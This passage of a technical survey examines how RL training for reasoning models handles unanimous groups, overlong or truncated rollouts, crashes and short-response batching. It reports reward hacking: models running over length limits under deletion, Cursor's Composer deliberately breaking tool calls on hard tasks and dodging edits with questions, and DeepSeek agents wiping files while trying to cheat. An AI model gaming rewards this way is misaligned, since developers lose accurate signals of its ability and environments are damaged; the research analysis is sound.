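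If there was no asymmetry to correct, the gains must come from the changed objective, which in effect gives more weight to hard prompts. For a prompt with solve rate $p$, doubling the credit multiplies the expected update from an affected group by $2-p$ without changing its direction. The factor is 1.9 at a 10 per cent solve rate and 1.6 at 40 per cent. Groups in which at least half of the responses are correct keep their old weight.

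The choice of settings supports this reading. The experiments used groups of 16, for which $\alpha^-$ is 1.26 at a 10 per cent solve rate and about 1.005 at 30 per cent. A factor of two would greatly overcorrect for most of the prompts it applies to, yet it performed better than a factor of 1.5.

### Prompts that are too hard

The highest discard rate comes from Li and colleagues' study of Sudoku puzzles presented as images. They took a model that had been given 300 worked examples but no reinforcement learning, and sampled 16 attempts at each of 1,024 puzzles on a nine-by-nine grid. When the attempts were divided into groups of eight, 99.7 per cent would have failed DAPO's filter, and every attempt in the discarded groups was wrong. On the two hardest levels, no group contained both right and wrong attempts. With groups of 16, the filter would still have discarded 99.4 per cent. At the rate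 for groups of eight, a system would have to generate about 2,700 attempts to keep one group.

The measurement used a fixed model, so it describes what DAPO would face if it started on the hardest puzzles, not what happened during a DAPO run. A model that had first trained on smaller grids lost 55 per cent of its groups on the same puzzles. In the full comparison, the model trained on a curriculum leading up to the large grids solved 22 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent for DAPO and 4 per cent for GRPO, which has no filter. The model never solved the puzzles in the lost groups, so keeping those groups in the batch would have taught it nothing.

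Starvation, in which hard prompts hardly ever contribute to an update, would explain why models learn slowly on them. Chakma and colleagues tested this explanation in five training runs with a small model and 1,023 mathematics problems. They compared prompts that earlier work had labelled easy, learnable and unlearnable. The model did improve on the unlearnable prompts, but slowly.

| Prompts | Steps per run with a mixed group | Rise in average reward per 100 steps |
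|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.26 | 0.380 |
| Learnable | 3.13 | 0.112 |
| "Unlearnable" | 2.14 | 0.042 |

A shortage of mixed groups explains at most part of why the "unlearnable" prompts improved slowly. They contributed about two thirds as often as the learnable ones but improved at little more than a third of the rate. Each of the 156 that the team tracked had a mixed group in at least one of the five runs, and 35 contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt but still improved slowly. When the unlearnable prompts contributed, dividing by the standard deviation gave them a slightly larger scale than easy prompts.

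Another possibility is that the rare correct answers to hard prompts are poor examples. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that earned full reward on a geometry problem by writing "40" with no reasoning. The study trained two models on subsets of a mathematics dataset and got the best results from easy and medium problems together, which beat the full dataset. It also trained a model on single problems, ten from each level of difficulty. Some of the hard problems improved the model's general accuracy, but many reduced it, in some cases to below its starting level.

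This seems to conflict with the success of doubling the credit for rare correct answers. But the hard problems in the single-problem experiment were ones the model had failed in all eight attempts, while the doubling applies to any group with fewer than half of its answers correct, which includes many prompts that would count as medium. The extra weight may help mainly on problems where a correct answer usually reflects sound reasoning, but neither study tests this.

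### Prompts that the model has mastered

A mastered prompt, on which every sampled rollout was correct, provides no training signal, so it does nothing to preserve the model's ability to solve it. Updates from other prompts change the same weights and can cause the model to lose that ability. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "correct-set turnover" for the resulting movement of problems into and out of the set the model solves. In one GRPO run on questions about images, accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems that the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising.

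Their remedy, ReMind, puts mastered prompts back into training:

1. When all eight responses to a prompt are correct, the prompt enters a queue with a probability of one in four.
2. Every fifth step, prompts from the queue replace up to a tenth of the batch, and the model answers them afresh.
3. A prompt with eight correct answers leaves the queue. One with any wrong answer goes to the back, and its mixed group contributes to the update like any other.

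Of 1,275 such reviews in one run, 269 (21 per cent) produced a mixed group. Some of these were due to chance rather than forgetting. If the model solves a prompt 97 per cent of the time and never changes, a group of eight will still include a wrong answer 22 per cent of the time. Two other measurements are better evidence that the model forgets. When the team delayed the review of mastered prompts by 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps, the gap in retention compared with immediate review grew with the delay. Among prompts that had left the queue by step 200, 11.5 per cent later failed a stricter test of 16 responses, compared with 15.3 per cent of the same prompts under ordinary GRPO.

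Reviews made up only about 2 per cent of the training prompts, but the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 60.3 to 64.1 per cent with GRPO and from 61.0 to 64.5 with DAPO. Three further GRPO runs with ReMind all scored about 64.2, although the team didn't repeat the runs without it. Much of the gain doesn't depend on tracking mastery, since reviewing prompts chosen at random from everything the model had already seen raised the GRPO score to 62.9, which is 70 per cent of the full improvement. More review didn't help, and the score fell to 62.8 when reviews took up 10 per cent of training.

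Dynamic sampling doesn't cause this forgetting, since keeping the unanimous groups wouldn't have prevented it unless a KL penalty applied to them. The filter will probably readmit a forgotten prompt the next time it is sampled, because its new group will probably be mixed. But the prompt isn't sampled again in a single pass through the data, or once ScaleRL has permanently removed it. ScaleRL's good final reward doesn't show whether its models forget, because gains on newly solved problems can offset losses on old ones in the average.

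### Learning from unanimous groups

Eight correct answers contain information even though they give GRPO no comparison to learn from. RL-ZVP, a method from Le and colleagues named for zero-variance prompts, gives these responses a nonzero advantage. According to Yu and colleagues, the size of that advantage depends on entropy, which is high at tokens where the model was undecided between several continuations. The idea is that a response's outcome depends more on those choices than on routine steps.

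In Qin and colleagues' comparison, RL-ZVP scored 61.9 per cent, against 60.3 for GRPO and 61.0 for DAPO. Using unanimous groups therefore did slightly better than discarding them, though the result appears to come from a single run. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) questions whether entropy is the right guide, since a high-entropy token may belong to a good step or a bad one. Its method, CPO, instead uses a token-level score designed to track correctness. When both methods trained only on unanimous groups, CPO scored 3.2 per cent higher on average.

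Other teams try to make fewer groups unanimous. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses each prompt's history to adjust how randomly the model picks tokens, so that prompts which have stopped producing mixed groups may produce them again. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a paper on training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, reports that widening the model's exploration cut the rate of unanimous groups by 17 per cent. After further measures, about 5 per cent of groups were still unanimous.

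## Rollouts that are cut off, masked or thrown away

Dynamic sampling drops a whole group when its rollouts all score the same. Systems also drop individual rollouts when something goes wrong, such as a response reaching the token limit before it gives an answer, a malformed tool call or an environment crash. No score is obviously right for such a rollout, so a developer has to pick one or leave the rollout out. That choice affects what the model learns to do when a task is going badly.

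### Four ways to treat an overlong rollout

Suppose a response reaches a limit of 16,000 tokens and the system stops it in mid-argument. Developers use four treatments:

- **Count it as a failure.** The response contains no final answer, so it gets a reward of 0, like any wrong answer.
- **Penalise its length.** The system subtracts a further amount from the reward, which usually grows as a response approaches the limit.
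- **Mask it.** The score counts towards the group average, but the response's own tokens have no weight in the update.
- **Delete it.** The system computes the group average from the other rollouts, as if this one had never existed.

The term "overlong filtering" can mean either masking or deletion, and the two have different effects.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward after a typical length penalty as

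$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda \max\left(0,\ \frac{L_i - L_{\text{safe}}}{L_{\text{max}} - L_{\text{safe}}}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the length at which the penalty begins, $L_{\text{max}}$ is the limit and $\lambda$ is the largest deduction. With a safe length of 12,000 tokens and a maximum deduction of half a point, a correct answer of 14,000 tokens earns 0.75. The penalty therefore also affects long responses that do finish, which none of the other treatments does directly. The penalty in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, described earlier, has no safe length and applies from the first reasoning token.

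The table shows the advantages under each treatment for a group of eight rollouts, in which three are correct, four finish with wrong answers and one runs over the limit. The advantages omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The penalty is half a point, and all the finished responses are short enough to avoid it.

| Treatment | Group average | Each correct rollout | Each finished wrong rollout | The overlong rollout |
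|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as a failure | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Penalise length | 0.313 | +0.688 | −0.313 | −0.813 |
| Mask | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Delete | 0.429 | +0.571 | −0.429 | 0 |

The first row is right if the overlong response would have ended in a wrong answer. If it would have ended in a correct one, its advantage should have been +0.5, and counting it as a failure trains the model away from reasoning that works.

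The choice between counting an overlong response as a failure and masking it matters more in algorithms that weight all tokens equally, as DAPO does. If the seven finished responses have 2,000 tokens each, the overlong one has 16,000 of the group's 30,000 tokens. Counting it as a failure then puts 53 per cent of the group's weight on making that response less likely. Masking it removes this weight, and if the system then averages over the remaining 14,000 tokens, each counts for more than twice as much as before.

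### Is a cut-off answer a failure?

The argument for masking is that the attempt ended because of the length limit rather than the model. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) points out that the limit can interrupt coherent reasoning just before the answer, especially early in training, which gives the model a false negative. Truncation can be common. In the first training stage described in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40 per cent of responses initially exceeded the 8,000-token limit.

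Whether a response that exceeds the length limit should score 0 depends on whether users will face the same limit. If they will, the response is useless to them and 0 is the right score. But developers often train with a shorter limit than they deploy with, because long responses take a lot of compute to generate. Some responses that score 0 in training would then have scored higher under the deployment limit.

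kalomaze, whose objection that masking exerts no pressure against long answers came up earlier, also makes a narrower complaint about DAPO. The masked rollout still lowers the average against which the system judges the others, so the algorithm uses the rollout for one purpose and ignores it for another. kalomaze regards these as two separate biases that interact unpredictably.

The first bias in fact partly makes up for the second. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, derive the expected update under masking and deletion for PPO, whose additional model is called the critic. The same algebra applies to large GRPO groups if the system doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Let $C$ be the event that a rollout finishes, and $R$ its reward. Apart from its overall size, the update is

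$$\nabla\,\mathrm{E}[R \mid C] + k\,\nabla \log P(C)$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the change in the model's weights that most rapidly increases what follows it. The first term improves the answers that finish. The second makes finishing more likely, and $k$ determines how strongly.

Under deletion, $k$ is zero. Under masking, it is the average reward of finished rollouts minus the average of all rollouts, which in the example is 0.429 − 0.375 = 0.054. Every finished rollout's advantage is higher by this amount in the "mask" row than in the "delete" row. When overlong rollouts count as failures, $k$ is the average reward of finished rollouts, 0.429, and the half-point penalty raises it to 0.929.

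Masking therefore exerts some pressure to finish, through the shifted average that kalomaze objects to. If a share $q$ of rollouts exceed the limit, and each would otherwise score 0, the pressure is $q$ times what it would be if they counted as failures. This is negligible when one rollout in a hundred exceeds the limit, but two fifths of the full pressure when 40 per cent do. kalomaze's claim that masking is "the absence of pressure" is strictly true of deletion and nearly true of masking when few rollouts exceed the limit.

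These averages leave out a further problem. Suppose the model is partway through an attempt that has gone wrong and has only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the right answer. Under deletion, finishing has an expected advantage of 0.10 − 0.429 = −0.329, whereas running over the limit has an advantage of zero. Under masking, finishing has an expected advantage of −0.275, and running over again has zero. Both treatments therefore favour continuing until the system stops the attempt. If running over counts as a failure, its advantage is −0.375, so giving the doubtful answer is better. Any training method that excludes one kind of bad outcome and penalises another creates this incentive, provided the model can detect when an attempt is going badly.

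### Experiments with overlong filtering

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* has the clearest comparison of ways to handle overlong responses. Its team trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in groups of 16 responses with an 8,000-token limit, and tested counting them as failures, masking them and deleting them when they exceeded the limit.

When overlong responses were deleted, accuracy among finished responses rose throughout, as intended, but the share of responses that ran over the limit also rose steadily, and accuracy over all responses fell. The team says this appears to be a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model improved the number it was trained on without getting better at the task. When overlong responses counted as failures, at first fewer responses ran over and total accuracy rose, while accuracy among finished responses dropped sharply. Masking gave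 results in between.

Overall accuracy is the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do, so it can rise while accuracy among finished responses falls. If a model finishes 60 per cent of its responses and gets 70 per cent of those right, its overall accuracy is 42 per cent. A model that finishes 90 per cent and gets 60 per cent of those right has an overall accuracy of 54 per cent, but it would look worse to a developer who measured only finished responses.

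All three models had the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition when tested with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which few responses reach. The treatments had changed response length more than reasoning ability. Counting overlong responses as failures also took less compute. In a related run, the first stage of training cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 without reducing accuracy at the longer limit, and later stages with longer limits improved accuracy further. The developers decided not to use a mask. Deletion also left fewer rollouts in each batch as more of them ran over the limit, so noisier updates may explain some of its poor performance.

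Zhou, Mang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different algorithm, PPO. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on open-ended programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they deleted overlong rollouts, which in PPO means removing them from the updates to both the model and the critic, the reward of finished responses improved while the share that ran over the limit approached 100 per cent. In a second experiment, on mathematics with an 8,192-token limit, deletion also led to more overlong responses and lower scores. The rise in unfinished responses under deletion is the best-supported finding about overlong filtering, since two teams have now seen it, with and without a critic, and the algebra predicts that nothing will stop it.

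The evidence on masking is much less clear. Zhou, Mang and colleagues also tried using overlong rollouts to update the critic but not the model itself. The table compares this method's best test scores, out of 100, with those of ordinary PPO, which uses overlong rollouts to update both.

| Task | Overlong rollouts kept | Overlong rollouts masked |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended programming | 12.90 | 13.91 |
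| Competition mathematics | 64.06 | 60.73 |
| Answering questions with a search tool | 39.48 | 41.74 |

Masking scored higher on two tasks and lower on one. But each score is the best checkpoint from a single run, and training was unstable with or without masking. Two of three runs of the masked version on the programming task collapsed. The full EasyPPO method masks overlong rollouts and also changes how the critic learns. It scored highest on all three tasks and didn't collapse in any of the tests, so most of the instability seems to have come from the critic. These scores are limited evidence about GRPO, which has no critic.

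Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, varied the amount of masking in GRPO-style training on programming problems. Masking every response that reached the length limit made test scores rise quickly and then fall. Their alternative masks a random selection of these responses, excluding any that the system has identified as incorrect or whose last 128 tokens repeat the 128 before them. Training was more stable with this method than with full masking or none, and ended with higher scores.

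More masking also made responses grow faster and level off closer to the length limit. Masking 30 per cent of eligible responses sped up growth about as much as masking all overlong ones. The paper's headline improvement of 17.6 per cent is a rise from 20.4 to 24.0 per cent on a programming benchmark for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It shouldn't be credited to the mask alone, because the method also changed how randomly the model picked tokens.

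*Part I* is more favourable to filtering, at least for shorter tasks. In tests on 8-billion-parameter models, filtering helped substantially with a limit of 8,000 tokens but very little with a limit of 20,000. According to the paper, many overlong responses at the longer limit were repetitive or had failed to stop, so there was little good reasoning to protect. More of the overlong responses at the shorter limit contained normal reasoning that was unfinished.

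This seems to conflict with the Skywork result, in which filtering at about the same limit gave no benefit. But the starting models differed, and Skywork's had been trained on a reasoning model's long answers. *Part I* also reports that filtering shortened responses at the 8,000-token limit and lengthened them at 20,000. Li, Huang and colleagues found only lengthening, and in Skywork's tests masking slowed the fall in length. The limit alone evidently doesn't determine whether responses get longer or shorter.

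*Part I* also argues that filtering may help a model learn when to stop. Without filtering, a growing share of overlong responses repeated themselves endlessly, while with filtering that share fell and stayed low. But the share can also fall because more normal responses run over. If 10 of 20 overlong responses are repetitive, the share is 50 per cent. If filtering allows 20 more normal responses to run over, the share drops to 25 per cent even though the model repeats itself just as often. Counting repetitive responses per hundred of all responses would show whether filtering reduced repetition.

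DAPO's own record is ambiguous. According to documentation for the training library veRL, quoted by kalomaze, most experiments in the DAPO paper, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it was "somehow overlapping" with the length penalty. kalomaze objects that only the penalty changes which responses earn more. In the worked example, the penalty's pressure to finish is about 17 times the mask's. A developer could reasonably use both, hoping that the penalty will eventually leave no cut-off responses to mask. But kalomaze notes that many public implementations of DAPO omit the penalty and keep the mask.

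The other case kalomaze discusses is Open-R1, a Hugging Face project. Its developers called overlong filtering "essential to stability", but later found that training rewards rose while test scores fell. They attributed the problem to small batches and reported that it disappeared when they raised the number of prompts per batch from 32 to 128. kalomaze suspects that the mask was the cause, because harder problems need longer answers, and reads the project's charts as showing that one of the larger-batch runs was also starting to decline. No run differed only in the mask, so the charts can't show which explanation is right, and kalomaze acknowledges that there are too many confounding variables to prove the point.

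### Stopping stragglers on purpose

In these experiments, a rollout ended when it reached a fixed limit. TAILROLL, the scheduler from Gholipour and colleagues, stops rollouts that are still within their limit, because they are holding up everyone else. It does so only under these conditions:

1. Fewer than half as many rollouts are running as at the step's peak.
2. The rollout is among the 5 per cent with the most work remaining, and the leading one has at least 1.5 times as much left as the first rollout outside that set.
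3. At least three other rollouts in its group have finished.
4. It has already produced at least 128 tokens.
5. The number stopped in this step is still below a cap, by default 5 per cent of the peak number running.

The system keeps the unfinished text but excludes it from the update. The paper doesn't specify whether the stopped rollout's score counts toward the group average, so the rollout could be either masked or deleted.

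The team tested termination on competition mathematics with a 14-billion-parameter model, groups of eight and an 8,000-token limit.

| Cap on stopped rollouts | Reward, averaged over the final 40 steps | Change in generation time |
|---|---|---|
| No termination | 0.779 | – |
| 2% | 0.830 | −18.9% |
| 5% | 0.823 | −25.0% |
| 10% | 0.758 | +9.3% |

The data are too thin to conclude that a little termination helps and too much harms. Each setting had one run of 40 steps, so a "final" average over 40 steps covers the whole run and is weak evidence of how well the model performed by the end. The run with the 10 per cent cap also took longer than the run with no termination. Stopping more rollouts shouldn't cause that by itself, so something else probably differed, such as how long the model's answers had become. Gholipour and colleagues suggest that the highest cap may have removed long rollouts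 that still carried a useful signal, but they did not isolate the cause.

These are also training rewards, so the stopping rule can change them even if the model stays the same. Suppose the system leaves stopped rollouts out of the reported average, and all of them would have been wrong. Stopping 5 per cent of rollouts would then raise an average of 0.779 to 0.820, close to the observed 0.823. The same calculation gives only 0.795 for the 2 per cent cap, so leaving out stopped rollouts couldn't explain all the results.

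In a longer experiment, with 300 steps on a different task, the reward was 0.763 with the full system and 0.761 without it. This is reassuring about the system as a whole but is weaker evidence about the stopping rule, because the responses were short, the full system also moved rollouts between machines, and the team didn't measure how often the rule was triggered.

The third condition is meant to ensure that each group can still support a comparison. Three rollouts are enough to calculate an average but often too few to learn from. On a prompt that the model solves 78 per cent of the time, three finished rollouts all have the same score in 49 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for a full group of eight. The cap on stopped rollouts may matter more than this minimum, because it keeps most groups well above it.

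### Crashes and timeouts

When a model works as an agent, a rollout can also fail because the environment breaks. The right treatment depends on what broke it.

DeepSeek counts crashes that the agent causes as failures. In its sandbox system, which runs millions of isolated environments at once, agents often delete essential programs, damage system files or even remove the whole file system, sometimes by accident and sometimes while trying to cheat on the task. If an agent crashes its environment, the system records a failed rollout and sends the training software what DeepSeek calls a "repercussion" signal. Solar Open 2's training process instead removes rollouts in which the environment failed, as described earlier.

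Counting a crashed rollout as a failure is right when the agent caused the crash, for example by wiping its own disk, because the model would never learn to avoid doing so if the rollout were removed. Removing the rollout is right when the cause was something like a power loss, since counting it as a failure penalizes the model for something it didn't do. When such faults hit every rollout with the same probability, the penalty is mostly harmless, because it lowers all expected rewards in the same proportion and doesn't change the direction of the update.

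Long rollouts are more likely to be interrupted by hardware faults. If hardware fails with a probability of 0.1 per cent per minute, a 10-minute rollout has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted and a three-hour rollout has a 16 per cent chance. Counting interrupted rollouts as failures creates an unintended length penalty. Removing them causes less distortion, because it makes long rollouts somewhat rarer in the batch but doesn't mark them as bad.

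It can be hard to tell what caused a rollout to fail. DeepSeek runs more than 2,500 environments on one physical machine, and reports that background work at this density can distort time-sensitive evaluations. A program that exceeds its time limit may be badly written, or it may be competing with hundreds of others. One agent can also cause another's crash. DeepSeek divides its machines into separate sections partly to stop a task that uses too much memory from exhausting resources shared with unrelated work. To address the timing problem, it gives higher priority to tasks in which speed matters. Measures like these make failures easier to attribute and therefore safer to count.

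### A model that learned to break its tool calls

Composer, the coding model behind the commercial code editor Cursor, is trained partly on how real users respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward. The team fixed this by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

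This could arise if the system compares rewards with the average across all tasks. Suppose that average is 0.5, and the model succeeds at a certain hard task 20 per cent of the time. An honest attempt then has an expected advantage of −0.3, while a discarded example has an advantage of zero. Training therefore discourages honest attempts but not broken calls, so broken calls make up a growing share of the model's output. GRPO uses a separate average for each prompt, which removes the general disadvantage of hard tasks. The model could still gain by breaking off individual attempts that were going badly, as in the example of the rambling answer. Cursor doesn't specify in the post which kind of average it uses.

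Jackson and colleagues don't report how often the broken calls occurred or how quickly they disappeared after the fix. The diagnosis is also the developer's own, and they describe no controlled comparison. But they had access to the training data, their explanation fits the algebra, and a company has little to gain from inventing a flaw in its own product.

They also describe a less obvious case, in which no examples were discarded. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not count against it. The model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are sometimes useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never discouraged asking more of them, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply. The developers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward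 function to stop it.

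## What training on faster responses does to reasoning

In the worked examples, a shortage of slow responses could push a model towards guessing or towards too much checking, depending on which slow responses were missing. Several teams have trained models on batches weighted towards short responses, some to save time and others to make models more concise. *SortedRL* trains on short responses first and on long ones soon afterwards. *Sample More to Think Less* trains only on the shortest responses to each prompt. *DARTS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps mostly short responses and one long one. *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) keeps every response but requests fewer per prompt when stragglers are common.

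| Experiment | Models | Training data | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SortedRL* | Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen2.5 32B | 5,000 logic puzzles; DAPO's mathematics problems | Unsorted batches |
| *Sample More to Think Less* | Phi-4-reasoning, 14B | 6,400 mathematics problems | GRPO with groups of eight |
| Wang and colleagues | Five Qwen models, 3B to 32B | DAPO's problems; MATH for the smallest model | GRPO with groups of eight |
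| Khan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B; Llama 3.2 3B | DAPO's problems | Fixed groups of 4, 8 or 16 |

None of the four reports repeating a training run with a different random seed, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

### Short responses first, or only short responses

SortedRL loads prompts in blocks, normally four batches' worth. It trains on the responses that finish first, then has the updated model answer the remaining prompts from scratch. It loads no new prompts until it has used the whole block, so a prompt with slow responses reaches the trainer only a few updates late.

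On the logic puzzles, this matched the ordinary run's score with 41 per cent fewer samples. The model also began writing longer answers about 150 steps earlier, so training on short responses first didn't make it terse. On mathematics, SortedRL scored 23.3 per cent on AIME 2024 after 600 updates, against 19.7 for the ordinary run, and 69.8 against 63.1 on AMC 2023, an easier competition. On grade-school problems it scored lower, at 92.0 against 95.2. (One sentence in the paper assigns the AIME scores to different runs, but the results table and the claimed gain of 18 per cent both fit this order.)

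Much of SortedRL's advantage may come from fresher data rather than sorting. In the mathematics experiment, the ordinary run made four updates from each set of 512 responses, so its data were stale by the later updates, while SortedRL generated new responses for every update. When the team sorted responses only after generating all of them, the model learned more slowly.

Sorting also changes which responses are compared when calculating each advantage. The puzzle runs used Reinforce++, an algorithm that compares a response with its whole batch instead of its group. In the earlier example, guesses were right 40 per cent of the time and checked answers 80 per cent. If guesses and checked answers land in separate batches, each has an average advantage of zero, so the advantages no longer favour checking. On the other hand, sorting stops the algorithm from comparing answers to hard problems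 with answers to easy ones.

An ablation in the same paper comes closest to testing what happens when a system always trains on whatever finishes first. The team removed the rule about finishing each block, so new prompts kept arriving and quick responses kept filling the batches. The validation score stalled below 1, whereas both main runs on the puzzles reached 2. Blocks of eight batches also did worse than blocks of four, and with an unlimited block, which gave the trainer only short responses, the model failed to improve. Favoring short responses was therefore harmless or helpful when brief, but stopped learning when permanent. The paper doesn't break the scores down by puzzle difficulty, so the model may have lacked long answers, hard puzzles or both.

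*Sample More to Think Less* introduces Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), which favors short responses throughout training but keeps every prompt. GFPO generates up to 24 responses per prompt, keeps the shortest few and computes the average reward from those. Training lasted 100 steps.

| Training | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Average tokens |
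|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.2% | 10,900 | 69.2% | 9,500 |
| GRPO, all 8 responses | 72.4% | 14,800 | 72.1% | 13,000 |
| Shortest 6 of 8 | 69.2% | 14,700 | 72.7% | 12,900 |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 70.2% | 13,900 | 73.4% | 12,000 |
| Shortest 8 of 24 | 70.4% | 12,600 | 71.7% | 11,100 |
| Shortest 4 of 24 | 70.3% | 13,000 | 72.3% | 11,000 |

Average accuracy barely changed. RollPacker keeps eight of every ten responses by default, which is closest to the "6 of 8" row, where length also barely changed. This is mildly reassuring about light overcommitment, at least over 100 steps.

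This is also the only one of the four papers that reports accuracy separately for hard problems. The team sorted the AIME 2025 problems by how often the original model had solved them. On the hardest quarter, which is only seven or eight problems, GRPO scored 26.6 per cent and most versions of GFPO scored slightly less. A version that kept eight responses for hard prompts but only four for easy ones scored 27.0 per cent. Across the whole test, GRPO solved 21 of the 30 problems at least 70 per cent of the time, while the GFPO version that kept the shortest 8 of 24 responses did so for only 18. The team found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate one.

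The team had GPT-4o label each sentence to see which parts of the reasoning had become shorter. On AIME 2025, keeping the shortest 8 of 24 responses cut the text that developed solutions from 8,300 tokens to 6,600, and the text that checked them from 3,100 to 2,300. Some of the removed text was plainly waste, as in one example where the GRPO model computed the same triangle's area six times. The shorter responses still contained more checking than the original model's average of 1,900 tokens.

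Training on faster responses may not reliably shorten a model's responses. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tried the "8 of 16" version on two models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and responses grew longer than under ordinary DAPO training. Early in the runs, responses looked shorter in the logs, but only because the software left discarded responses out of the average.

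Nohara and colleagues suspect that the filter prevented training from penalising long wrong answers. This fits the earlier result that leaving a response out is equivalent to giving it the average score of those kept. Discarding long responses doesn't reward short ones, and if most of the long ones are wrong, it removes some of the pressure to keep answers short. The original experiment had other restraints that the reproduction lacked, including a length penalty in the reward and a KL penalty that held the model near a starting point with shorter answers. Those restraints can't be the full explanation, because the GRPO run in the original experiment had them too and still produced much longer answers.

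### Keeping one long response, or discarding none

DARTS generates between 8 and 16 responses to each prompt, with more for prompts whose response lengths have varied most. It keeps the seven shortest, plus the longest one that finished within the limit. For the most variable prompts, about 5 per cent of the total, it keeps the first eight to finish.

The single long response matters most when only slow answers are correct. Suppose a prompt has twelve responses, of which eight are quick and wrong and four are slow and correct. Training on all twelve gives a push towards the slow method of 0.22 per response. Training on the first eight to finish gives no push, because they are all wrong. Training on the seven shortest and the longest gives 0.11. Wang and colleagues point out that a long correct response earns more credit when most of the others are wrong, and here its advantage rises from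 0.67 to 0.875. But only one of the eight responses is slow and correct, compared with four of the twelve, so the push per response is half as strong. It also falls to zero if the longest response is wrong, even if the other three slow ones are right.

Training ran 1.29 to 1.77 times as fast as with the standard system, and the average score on five mathematics benchmarks stayed close to the baseline. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks outside mathematics, four of the five models scored higher than with ordinary training and one scored 1.4 points lower. The average rose from 66.3 to 68.6. A stronger length penalty, tried as a simpler alternative, lowered scores by 2 to 7 per cent.

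The 14-billion-parameter model's responses were shorter than the baseline's early and midway through training, then lengthened after about 300 steps. The team also plotted response lengths for one prompt whose correct answers tended to be long, and the correct answers were still longer than the wrong ones after training. This is encouraging, but it is only one prompt, and the paper gives no accuracy figures by difficulty.

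Khan and colleagues' method is a useful contrast because it involves no selection among responses. It chooses the group size $G$ that maximises

$$\log_2 G - \lambda\,\hat{p}(G)$$

where $\hat{p}(G)$ is the estimated chance that the longest response in a group will exceed 1.25 times the median. The weight $\lambda$ rises when stragglers are more frequent than a target rate and falls when they are rarer. The system makes this choice before generating the responses, and then trains on all of them.

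Models trained on faster responses wrote shorter answers than models trained with fixed groups of eight in 11 of 12 tests, and their answers were about 3 per cent shorter on average across all 12. Their accuracy was the same or higher in every test, counting a problem as solved if any of four attempts was correct. The largest gains were ten percentage points on AMC 2023, or four problems out of 40.

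Khan and colleagues suggest that the controller acts as an implicit length penalty. This is doubtful, because a long response affects the size of later groups but not its own reward. During GRPO training, the Qwen model's responses also averaged 735 tokens with the controller, compared with 727 to 733 with fixed groups. The method also changes the number of updates, because each update uses 64 responses regardless of how many prompts they come from. Either that difference or chance could explain a 3 per cent change in length.

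### Long responses and hard problems

Wrong answers are usually longer than correct ones. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong answers on a standard mathematics test averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while correct ones averaged under 3,000. Harder problems could account for some of the gap, as in the earlier comparisons of length and score.

Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) generated 20 responses to each of 90 competition problems with four reasoning models. They excluded responses that hit the length limit, so truncation doesn't explain their results.

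| Model | Shortest response correct | Random response correct | Longest response correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Harder questions still needed longer reasoning overall. Among responses to the same question, longer ones were often, but not always, more likely to be wrong. *Sample More to Think Less* examined AIME 2025 problems for which a GRPO-trained model gave both correct and wrong answers, and found this pattern on 72 per cent of them.

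A system that leaves out slow prompts loses hard problems, while one that leaves out the slowest responses to each prompt loses a larger share of failures, along with many correct answers. Hassid and colleagues give some evidence that training on what remains can help. They fine-tuned two models on the shortest, the longest or a random worked solution to each problem. The shortest solutions produced better accuracy and shorter reasoning, while the longest produced longer reasoning with no significant gain. But these models imitated chosen solutions, whereas reinforcement learning also learns from failures.

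The model affects whether keeping the first responses to finish selects mainly among prompts or among responses to the same prompt. Nohara and colleagues measured the spread of response lengths as a fraction of the average length. For a base model with no reasoning training, the spread was 1.10 among responses to the same prompt and 0.45 between prompts. For a model trained to imitate a reasoning model's long answers, the figures were 0.45 and 0.50. In the base model, keeping the first to finish would therefore select mainly among responses to the same prompt. The earlier finding by Xu and colleagues that prompts account for most of the variation in length may not apply to such base models.

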